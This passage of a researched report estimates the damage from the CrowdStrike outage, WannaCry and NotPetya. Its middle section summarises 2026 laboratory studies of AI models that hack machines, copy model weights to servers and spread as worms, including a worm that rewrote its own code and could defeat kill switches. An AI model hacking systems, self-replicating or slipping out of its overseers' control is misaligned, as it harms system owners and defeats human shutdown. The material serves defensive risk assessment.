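If the same 8 percent applied worldwide, people had to repair roughly 700,000 computers by hand. The number may have been much higher, since one hospital group is a poor guide to other organizations. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete.

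#### Losses and airlines

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix (2024), a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure. It put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion.

Airlines lost about $860 million in the CrowdStrike outage. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500, compared with about three-quarters of the largest health care companies and banks. Airlines also had the highest average loss, $143 million, while the average manufacturer lost $6 million. Delta was still struggling days later, after thousands of cancelled flights, and the US Department of Transportation opened an investigation, according to a CNN report reposted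 on the blog apicciano.

Parametrix published its estimate five days after the outage, before most companies could have added up their losses. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* points out that the estimate covers only lost revenue and extra expenses. The estimate also leaves out smaller American companies and most of the rest of the world. The total loss was therefore probably higher, unless Parametrix's model overestimated the losses of the companies it covered.

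Insurance estimates provide a rough check on Parametrix's figure. Parametrix expected insurers to pay for no more than 10 to 20 percent of the Fortune 500's losses. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. CyberCube's preliminary estimate of insured losses was $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. If insurance covered 10 to 20 percent of everyone's losses, that estimate implies a total of $2 billion to $15 billion. This range includes Parametrix's figure, but it is wide enough to include one twice as high.

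#### Hospitals

Some hospitals were hit much harder than ECU Health. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper, Healthcare Brew reports. Mass General Brigham cancelled all non-urgent visits that Friday but kept its emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. Harris Health in Texas cancelled outpatient appointments and elective procedures.

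Tully and colleagues tried to measure the effect across the United States. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours they counted how many of each hospital's addresses responded and recorded an outage when the count fell unusually far below its average for the previous two weeks. They also tested the connections through which hospitals share health records with other software.

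They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent. The disruption affected 1,098 separate services, of which 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as viewing scans or monitoring babies during labour. More than half of the others were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most outages were short. Address scans found problems at 553 hospitals, and the study's percentages imply that 58 percent of these recovered within six hours, while 43 had outages of more than two days.

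CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, used CrowdStrike or had really gone down (Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*). It also complained that the researchers had ignored an unrelated failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud service (Becker's Hospital Review, *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*).

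These are fair criticisms of the exact count, but the result still has value. Failures of the health record connections rose from an average of six a day to 128 on July 19, far too large a rise to be chance, though the Azure failure could have caused some of them. The address scans found most of the affected hospitals, but Tully and colleagues do not say how many hospitals would appear to have an outage in these scans on an ordinary day. The figure of 759 could therefore be too high. It could also be too low for the whole country, because the study covered only hospitals with one brand of records software and could not easily detect systems behind firewalls.

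The study did not measure what happened to patients. The American research on ransomware found more deaths among patients who were in hospital when an attack began, but those attacks usually disrupted hospitals for much longer than six hours. Applying the same increase to the CrowdStrike outage would therefore be a mistake.

### Comparing the damage

| | Slammer | Conficker | CrowdStrike outage |
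|---|---|---|---|
| Machines reached | At least 75,000 | 5 to 15 million | About 8.5 million |
| Time | Over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Over a million within about six weeks | 78 minutes |
| Data destroyed | None by design | None known | None known |
| Recovery time | Blocking began within an hour; full recovery not measured | Millions still infected after a year | Hours for many machines; about 99 percent back within ten days |
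| Estimated cost | No good estimate | Over $13 billion in 2025 dollars, probably far too high | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone |

The number of machines affected is a poor guide to the harm. Conficker infected about as many computers as CrowdStrike crashed, but most of its victims could keep working. Slammer infected about a hundredth as many and still interrupted banking and emergency services, because its traffic stopped other machines from communicating.

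Of the three, the CrowdStrike outage is the most useful comparison for the cost of the 2017 attacks, since it also left organisations without working computers. Dividing the $5.4 billion in Fortune 500 losses by the 8.5 million machines affected worldwide gives about $640 per machine, which is too low because it leaves out other organisations' losses. Maersk, Merck and Mondelez lost roughly $9,000 for each machine that NotPetya hit.

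The CrowdStrike outage probably cost less than $9,000 per crashed computer, and much less than NotPetya cost per wiped one. Parametrix put the average loss at about $44 million for each affected Fortune 500 company. At $9,000 per machine, that would mean an average of fewer than 5,000 crashed computers per company, which seems low for companies of this size, when one Massachusetts health system had 45,000.

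Part of that difference must come from the destroyed data, but how much is unclear from this comparison. CrowdStrike's customers had help from the company that caused the problem, and within hours they knew what was wrong and how to fix it. They didn't have to search their networks for an intruder or worry that a repaired computer would be infected again. Maersk also lost the directory that its whole network depended on, which made every other repair harder.

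If a wiper hit 8.5 million business computers and cost as much per machine as NotPetya, about $9,000, direct losses would be about $77 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because the $9,000 comes from three multinationals that lost large parts of their networks, and an average victim might lose much less. Losses could also be higher, because Maersk relied on outside technicians to rebuild its systems, and there might not be enough of them if thousands of companies needed help in the same week.

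## Worms driven by AI models in laboratory tests

WannaCry and NotPetya could use only the methods their makers had given them. In 2026 researchers tested worms that instead use an AI model to look for weaknesses in each machine and choose an attack to fit. The worms worked, but only against deliberately vulnerable machines, and the one that researchers tested on a whole network spread far more slowly than NotPetya.

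AI could also help people write new exploits for a conventional worm before they release it. The worm would still have a fixed set of methods, but it could spread as fast as NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts on how much this would add to the risk.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a prototype worm that uses an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. The model was released in 2025, fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), and had no extra training for hacking. Infected machines that are too weak to run the model send their prompts to infected machines that can. The worm therefore doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut off its access.

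The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines built to imitate a company network. They had planted at least one flaw on every machine. Some were published software bugs, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started with no information about which machine had which flaw.

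On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Guan and colleagues also say it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 identified flaws. The worm spread much further than WannaCry could have, because many of the machines ran Linux and WannaCry's exploit, EternalBlue, works only on Windows.

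The worm gained control in only 44 percent of attempts. In two-thirds of the failures, it had picked a suitable attack but written faulty code. It spread as far as it did because other copies kept trying the same machines. Repeated attempts work well on an unmonitored network, but on a real one each failure gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

Guan and colleagues also tested three flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not discover these flaws, and for two of them it could look up a document with public instructions for exploiting them. The result shows that the worm can use instructions its model had not seen in training, whereas WannaCry's makers would have had to release a new version to add an exploit.

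Guan and colleagues say the prototype can take in a new flaw within hours of its publication. Their trials show that it can use recent flaws, but did not measure how soon after publication it can do so. They also say it uses no zero-days.

### Much slower than earlier worms

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. NotPetya infected 62,000 of Maersk's machines in seven minutes. Guan and colleagues explain that the Toronto worm has to query its model hundreds of times for each target.

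In the earlier equation for a worm that tries addresses at random, b = r·N / 2³², AI raises *N*, the number of vulnerable machines, because a machine now counts if it has any weakness the model can use. But AI also greatly lowers *r*, the number of addresses each infected machine tries per hour. Code Red's growth implies an *r* of about 21,000. The whole Toronto network gained about one infection every seven hours, even though every machine on it was vulnerable.

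A larger *N* can't make up for the fall in *r*. Code Red's targets occupied about one internet address in 12,000, so *N* could rise at most 12,000-fold even if every address held a vulnerable machine, and *r* falls by a larger factor. A worm as slow as the prototype therefore could not match Code Red's speed, however many flaws it could exploit.

The number of infections also grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, possibly because all the copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs and extra copies added no computing power. A real worm might speed up as it took over machines with GPUs. It might also start more slowly, and Guan and colleagues warn that their times may be optimistic for an attacker who begins with a single GPU. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its own working model and launched a new copy in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

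Five days would give defenders time to act. If someone noticed a worm like this, even a shutdown that took hours, as Maersk's did, would be fast enough.

### A network without defenders

The test network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and every machine could contact every other. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He thought even basic monitoring could flag some of its activity. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, made a similar point in Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), but he had no doubt that the capability was real and growing.

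Guan and colleagues accept most of this. They call the density of flaws artificial and say they tested how well the worm reasons about its targets, not whether it can evade defenders or find a few weak machines among many strong ones. But they left out any means of hiding to avoid making the prototype more useful to criminals, and a real attacker would probably add some. The trials are good evidence that a small, free model can choose and carry out many different attacks, but poor evidence of how far it would get in a real company.

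Live Science took its headline from Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, who said that if you patch one hole, the worm finds another. This is true of any single patch, but the planted flaws were published bugs and bad settings, which owners can generally fix. If a company fixed all of them, the prototype would have no way in, though few companies manage this. NotPetya got through a company that had patched 97 percent of its computers, so a nearly complete defence was already inadequate in 2017. Against an AI-driven worm, the company would have to be nearly perfect about many kinds of flaw at once.

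A kill switch like WannaCry's would be less dependable in a worm that can edit its own code. Several times, the prototype worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues therefore did not trust any safety check the worm could reach, and isolated it with controls outside the virtual machines.

### Palisade's replication tests

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they tested whether a model could break into a server and leave a working copy of a model there, including its weights, the large files of numbers that make up a model.

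The test conditions made the task easy. The researchers gave the model the target's address and told it to break in and make the copy. The target ran a web application with one simple flaw and no defences. It also stored login details for the whole server in a place where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. The server had GPUs powerful enough to run the copy.

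| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model's instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate therefore measures its skill at the task, not its ability to copy itself. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6 percent with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. These rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for judging what a model can do but makes a large difference. With refusals counted, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 7 percent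 of its runs.

In a further experiment, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each server had a different flaw, and each new copy attacked the next server. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

This was one successful run, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. Air and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen model one step at a time, and its success rate fell from 19 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If each step allowed only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. A worm that kept trying would do better, as the Toronto worm did.

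Each step in the chain took about 54 minutes, close to Code Red's doubling time when it returned in August 2001. But Code Red found its own victims, while Palisade's researchers set up the test so that each copy would find the next server under the same name. Air and colleagues think finding servers with suitable GPUs and an exploitable flaw is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory.

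Size is another obstacle. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, whereas Slammer fitted into a single small message. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data around a monitored network would probably look suspicious. O'Reilly told Goldman the same about AI-driven worms in general, but expected the transfers to become less conspicuous as models get smaller.

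Air and colleagues are less reassured, because companies that work with AI routinely move files like these. They also cite a 2024 report in which the median organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion. By then, the Toronto worm would have taken over most of its test network.

### Household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026) work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they warn that a worm might not need powerful servers. They wrote on October 12 that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes. Such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

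A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

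The test conditions favored the models. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. In one test described in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, but the devices had an access port that required no password. Anthropic's researchers called those results an upper bound and wrote that they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

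They also connected 15 real television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The Toronto trials took hundreds of queries per target. If a worm needed 300 answers of 200 tokens each to break into one device, the 15 boxes would take almost two days to produce them. Zhou and Freeman likewise say that such a worm might take days to double.

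A worm this slow could still reach a great many devices if people rarely updated or checked them, and it could persist for a long time, as Conficker did. Household devices were already a target before AI-driven worms, which may be partly why Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, describes the threat as "less novel than it seems". According to Zhou and Freeman, AI adds the possibility that the worm could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself.

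### Outside the laboratory

There seems to be no confirmed case of a worm like these spreading in the wild, though a slow, quiet one might go unnoticed for some time. Guan and colleagues say their prototype never left its isolated network, and they are not publishing the code.

Guan and colleagues cite a real espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. People still made decisions at four to six points in each operation, so the campaign was closer to a very efficient manual intrusion than to a worm.

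### A survey on AI and elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) about AI that helps a person write an elite exploit such as EternalBlue. They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave.

Respondents compared two scenarios. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 found that the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months. In this scenario, anyone could download the models, which had no safeguards.

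In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high. The median estimate of total expected damage that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which multiplies attackers' abilities, their willingness and the likely damage, gave an increase in expected damage of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major attack.

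These answers are less independent than they look because respondents had read an early version of Halstead and Righetti's report. Their broad agreement with the report about the size of the risk is therefore unsurprising. They disagreed considerably about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The estimates also start high. If expected damage reached at least $10 billion after rising no more than fivefold, respondents must have expected at least $2 billion a year even without better AI. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two 2017 worms together cost about $11 billion, and their dataset has no other major worm since 2009, so the average is less than $1 billion a year. Respondents may have allowed for a small chance of a much worse attack, which would be reasonable because a short period can easily miss rare disasters. They may also have guessed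 too high. The tripling is probably more informative than the dollar amounts, because an error that affects both scenarios in the same proportion would leave the ratio unchanged.

The events of 2026 can't show whether the forecasts were right, because the forecasts depended on AI reaching a certain level by the end of 2025. The leading models at that time were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits.

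The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts came before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti think the dates now look conservative. When they wrote, Halstead and Righetti did not consider the threshold met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

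### AI for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of testers, in an effort called Project Glasswing. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI security, told Goldman that people had spent "literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs" with Mythos.

Ari Herbert-Voss, chief executive of the security company RunSybil, said that most organisations already have more vulnerabilities than they can deal with, and need to know which ones would let an attacker in. The hospitals that WannaCry infected support his point. They had not installed a patch that was already available, and a tool that only found more flaws would have given them more patches to install.

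AI may also help with installing patches. Guan and colleagues suggest using it to check that patches work, which would remove one reason for delay. They also propose adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses. A company that did this would have an advantage over an attacker, because it could search its own network openly and would know everything on it.

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about two policies for AI models that can help write elite exploits. One was to give trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before anyone could download the model. The other was to keep the model on the company's own servers, with safeguards against misuse. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would lower the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

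Several people doubted that a four-month head start would be enough for defenders. NotPetya still found unpatched machines three and a half months after Microsoft released its patch. A head start would help more if it went to software makers that could update their customers' machines automatically.

Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Safeguards would do nothing against a worm like the Toronto prototype, whose model anyone can already download. Guan and colleagues recommend defending against such worms by dividing networks into small compartments and checking every access request, even from inside the company. Both measures can slow a worm even if no one knows in advance which flaw it will use.

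## What limited the damage

Halstead and Righetti count about 230,000 computers infected by WannaCry in its first seven hours, or roughly one in 1,700 of the 400 million or so running versions of Windows that it could have attacked. NotPetya wrecked nearly every Windows machine at some companies but spread only inside networks it had already entered. The losses of 2017 are a fair guide to future ones if something inherent in software attacks limited the damage, but a later worm could do far more harm if the limit was luck or the attackers' own choice.

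### Why the worms did not reach more machines

Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, and Halstead and Righetti think many potential victims had installed it by then. But its effect is easy to overstate. They cite data from 2008 to 2014 suggesting that half of users install a patch within about 100 days. If Windows users were still that slow in 2017, the patch had protected less than half of the possible victims by May 12, and more than 200 million machines still had the flaw. The patch can't explain why WannaCry reached so few of those machines. Conficker also appeared after a patch and still infected millions of machines.

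Newer software gave better protection. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that the vulnerable versions ran on only about a fifth of the world's computers. The patch and the newer software were defences, but there was also some luck, because the NSA found out about the theft early enough to warn Microsoft. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue before the patch existed, a worm could have attacked all 400 million machines.

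The kill switch probably made a bigger difference than the patch. Kryptos Logic estimated that it prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, 60 to 70 times the number in the first seven hours. Counting reinfections inflates that figure, but even a tenth of it would be six times the actual outbreak. Hutchins's quick work was a defence, but it stopped the worm only because the worm's makers had included a kill switch. According to Halstead and Righetti, Hutchins later suggested that WannaCry escaped slightly before its makers meant to release it. If so, they might have removed the kill switch from a finished version.

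NotPetya had no such flaw, but its makers limited its spread by delivering it through Ukrainian tax software and not having it search the internet for victims. Halstead and Righetti argue that it could have spread around the world with one simple change, letting it use EternalBlue between networks as WannaCry did. Many organisations had patched by late June because of WannaCry, but hundreds of thousands of internet addresses were still contacting WannaCry's kill switch in late May, so unpatched machines were not scarce. One of them could be enough for NotPetya to get into a company and start stealing passwords.

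Timing may also have limited the damage. Pain (2023) says in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, a study for the insurers' group the Geneva Association, that NotPetya hit only a few multinationals partly because its release did not coincide with a Ukrainian tax-filing deadline. The attackers redirected M.E.Doc's updates for little more than three hours, so the number of firms using the program that morning would have mattered. Pain calls the timing accidental, though the attackers chose the day.

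Anyone could download EternalBlue after the leak, but few people had both the skill to build a reliable worm and a reason to destroy data with it, which limited the number of attacks. Smominru's operator wanted money, and the developer of EternalRocks added no destructive payload. This limit could weaken if more people had the skill. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert gave a 41 percent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if AI enabled many lone hackers to write elite exploits. The median superforecaster gave a 15 percent chance. Respondents pointed out that lone hackers are numerous and less restrained than states, and that an unskilled one might cause enormous damage by accident.

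### Why each infection did not do more harm

Slammer and Conficker did little harm to each machine they infected because they carried no destructive payload. WannaCry and NotPetya destroyed data, but most of their large victims were doing business again within weeks.

Johansmeyer (2023) argues in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* that damage from a cyberattack is typically quicker and cheaper to undo than physical destruction. He compares two attacks on energy companies. Hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline in the United States in May 2021, and it was working again within five days. A missile struck Ukraine's Syvash wind farm in 2022, and nine months later nobody knew when it would return to service.

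The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the wind farm was in a country at war, where even minor repairs can be difficult. But the difference is real, because a wiper usually leaves the hardware intact, so technicians can reinstall the software. Maersk did most of this work in about ten days, and CrowdStrike's customers had about 99 percent of their Windows machines back online in the same time.

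Reinstalling software does not undo all the harm done while the computers were down, such as Merck's lost sales or any patient deaths. Recovery also depends on surviving data and, in some cases, outside help. Maersk needed the one copy of its directory that had survived because of a power cut, and it relied on technicians from Deloitte and IBM, whose networks still worked. If the same worm had disabled those companies, Maersk's recovery would have taken much longer.

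Some software attacks can do lasting physical damage. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* describes the malware that Russian hackers used against Kyiv's power grid in December 2016. The malware could in theory have damaged equipment by switching off its protective relays, but that part of the attack failed. An attacker needs to know the particular equipment to do this. The damage from ordinary wipers and ransomware will therefore remain reversible, but that isn't true of every software attack.

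Uninfected organisations also reduced the harm by taking over some of the infected ones' work. Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya caused no measurable loss to customers who had several other suppliers. During WannaCry, the English trusts that turned emergency patients away could send them to other hospitals.

This protection weakens as a worm spreads. An exporter can switch to another shipping line if a worm disables one, but not if it disables them all. The patch, the kill switch and NotPetya's restricted spread reduced the number of victims, which also left more rival companies and neighbouring hospitals able to help.

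| Limit | Cases | What it reduced | Kind of limit | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and newer Windows versions | WannaCry, NotPetya | Machines hit | Defence, helped by the NSA's warning | The worm uses an unknown flaw or stolen passwords |
| Kill switch | WannaCry | Machines hit | Luck, through the attackers' mistake | The worm has no such check |
| Delivery through Ukraine, no internet scanning | NotPetya | Machines hit | Attackers' choice, perhaps with some luck in timing | The attacker wants worldwide damage |
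| Few people with both skill and motive | EternalBlue after the leak | Number of attacks | Scarce skill and attackers' choice | Exploits become easy to make |
| No destructive payload | Slammer, Conficker | Harm per machine | Attackers' choice | Someone adds one |
| Systems that people can rebuild | NotPetya, CrowdStrike outage | Harm per machine | Lasting feature, with luck at Maersk | Backups are gone, technicians are too few or equipment breaks |
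| Rivals and neighbours with spare capacity | WannaCry, NotPetya | Harm per machine | Lasting feature, but only in limited outbreaks | The worm hits most of an industry or region |

The two lasting features both reduce the harm per machine. Luck and the attackers' choices did much to limit the number of machines affected, and a defender can't count on either.

Johansmeyer wrote in The Loop that NotPetya's modest effect on Ukraine's economy suggests a limit to the harm cyberattacks can do, and that people may worry too much about runaway code. His list of 24 costly events since 1998 gives this view some support. None cost $100 billion, even on the inflated estimates for the older worms, and if luck alone had kept losses down, at least one would probably have gone very badly. But only two major worms have appeared since 2009. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya stayed within the networks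 it had entered. Two cases are too few to show that the next worm will have a similar weakness.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, has a more general explanation of why states' cyberattacks accomplish less than people expect. He sees them as a form of subversion, like placing a spy in an enemy's factory. The attacker secretly exploits a weakness in a system and uses the system against its owner. Most of the work goes into finding the weakness and staying hidden.

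He argues that this creates a "trilemma" between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces its first effects. Intensity is how badly the attack affects each target and how many targets it affects. Control covers both the target's systems and the consequences of the attack. Improving one tends to make the other two worse. Attackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. If they go after more systems, someone is more likely to notice, and the malware may spread where they did not want it. If they test and aim it carefully, the work takes longer and the effects are usually smaller.

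Maschmeyer's evidence comes from five Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers spent 31 months preparing the 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid. It cut off enough power for about 600,000 households, but engineers restored it within 75 minutes. The hackers also tried to damage equipment, but failed because they had overlooked that the system reversed the order of network addresses. NotPetya took only six months to develop and reached 65 countries. Maschmeyer thinks the hackers lost control of it, and he cites ESET's view that they had underestimated how far it would spread.

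In October 2017 the same group released BadRabbit, which shared most of NotPetya's code. This time the hackers made the encryption reversible, and victims had to click on a fake software update to install the malware. BadRabbit took twelve months to develop and hit only about 200 targets. In Maschmeyer's view, the group gained control but lost speed and intensity.

Comparing BadRabbit with NotPetya gives weaker evidence than their very similar code suggests. Maschmeyer dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, about three months before work on NotPetya. The hackers were developing both at once, so the extra months may have had little to do with control. And 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd for a better-aimed attack on Ukraine. One explanation Maschmeyer cites is that the fake updates were a decoy, and that the hackers had already broken into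 their important Ukrainian targets by other means.

WannaCry fits the theory quite well. Its makers may have had less than a month to add EternalBlue, it spread widely, and a stranger took control of its kill switch. Conficker fits only in part. It reached millions of machines, and for months no one but its author could give them instructions, but it did little to each machine, and its size attracted the researchers who blocked most of its communications.

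The trilemma limits what an attacker can achieve politically, but not necessarily the damage. Maschmeyer counts NotPetya's spread abroad as a setback for Russia because it led to sanctions and indictments, while Ukraine kept its pro-European course. For Maersk and Merck, Russia's loss of control meant more damage. An attacker who wants as much destruction as possible can give up control for speed and scale, and the trilemma would then limit the attack mainly through mistakes made in haste.

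Healey (2022) objected in Lawfare that Maschmeyer's assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations always face the trilemma because they rely on secret exploitation. But a fast worm needs secrecy mainly until its release. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so discovering it after release did little to protect them. The need for secrecy is a much stronger limit on spies and on slow worms meant to spread for weeks before doing anything.

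### What worse versions might have cost

Halstead and Righetti try four methods and estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017.

The first estimate extends WannaCry's growth from the seven-hour mark, when it had infected 230,000 machines and caused $2 billion in damage. It assumes that the worm had no kill switch, nobody had patched, and infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours. Eight hours after that mark, the worm would have infected 24 million machines and caused $210 billion in damage. Thirteen hours after it, the worm would have infected all 400 million vulnerable machines and caused $3.9 trillion in damage.

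Halstead and Righetti think the higher figures are much too high, because the worm would have slowed as it ran out of new machines and people would have had time to disconnect. Running out of machines makes little difference until late in the outbreak. With 400 million vulnerable machines, the growth equation used earlier for Code Red gives about 22 million infections after the extra eight hours, close to the 24 million from constant doubling. After 13 hours it gives about 205 million, or half the total. The number of infections would therefore have depended mostly on how quickly people responded. The extra eight hours would have lasted until about 11 p.m. UTC on a Friday, when many European offices had nobody there to disconnect computers, though many of those computers would also have been off.

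Two other methods scale up NotPetya's effects in Ukraine:

- Ukraine's finance minister put the cost at up to 0.5 percent of GDP. The same share of world output would be $408 billion. Johansmeyer's lower figure of 0.2 percent would give about $163 billion.
- A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had ruined 5 percent of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti apply this to two billion computers worldwide, at $500 each, and get $25 billion. But 5 percent of two billion is 100 million, and replacing that many at $500 each would cost $50 billion, before counting any lost business.

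Both calculations assume that a worm could do everywhere what NotPetya did in Ukraine. NotPetya got into so many Ukrainian companies because most of them used the same tax program. No tax program is that common worldwide, so the attackers would have needed another way in.

The fourth method uses a 2019 Lloyd's of London study of a hypothetical ransomware attack called Bashe. The ransomware arrives by email, spreads through a company's network once an employee opens it, and then sends itself to everyone in the infected machines' address books. In the mildest scenario, it encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion, of which $26 billion is indirect. In the worst, it reaches 613,000 companies, also deletes backups, and costs $193 billion.

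These scenarios have problems too. The average loss per infected company is about $340,000 in the mildest scenario and $315,000 in the worst. Deleting the backups therefore seems to add nothing to a typical company's loss, which is hard to believe unless the additional companies infected in the worst scenario are much smaller. Lloyd's also assumed that the malware would infect only about 15 percent of the machines at a typical affected company. Halstead and Righetti note that NotPetya infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and that WannaCry infected a similar share at Telefónica. On the other hand, Lloyd's assumed that many employees would open the email.

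Halstead and Righetti chose their estimate of about $100 billion partly by judgement. They doubt totals above $200 billion because defenders would respond, and they find totals above $100 billion less plausible because damage may not rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to stop work once a tenth of its machines are infected, so further infections add less to its losses. Technicians can also reuse a repair method on many machines. Both points are reasonable, but neither leads to a particular number.

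### Combining machines and cost per machine

The total is the number of machines hit multiplied by the average cost of each. Halstead and Righetti's main estimate for WannaCry, $1 billion, works out at about $4,300 for each of 230,000 machines. The mildest Bashe scenario has far more machines and a lower cost for each:

WannaCry: 230,000 × $4,300 ≈ $1 billion

Bashe: 30,000,000 × $2,800 ≈ $84 billion

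The number of machines rises 130-fold while the cost per machine falls by about a third, so the total cost rises about 85-fold. Easier repairs would save a lot of money, but not enough to offset the increase in infections.

Halstead and Righetti argue for a lower cost per machine, but the cost might not fall at all. In a large outbreak, rivals and repair firms may be infected too, leaving less spare capacity. At the roughly $9,000 per machine that Maersk, Merck and Mondelez lost, 30 million infections would cost $270 billion. The $9,000 figure is probably too high for an average victim, but $100 billion is still not a firm ceiling.

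An older estimate is of similar size. In 2004 the researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a worst-case network worm would cause $52 billion to $103 billion in damage, according to *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004), a post to a network operators' mailing list. Donelan objected that some people rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, so businesses may already have budgeted for much of the cost. This is fair for routine reinstallation, but it does not account for lost data or the cost of rebuilding every machine in the same week while the business cannot operate.

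### Would the same worm do as much damage now?

Halstead and Righetti think better security may have lowered the risk since 2017. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code, so it might detect an infected machine that suddenly contacts many others, even if the worm uses a zero-day.

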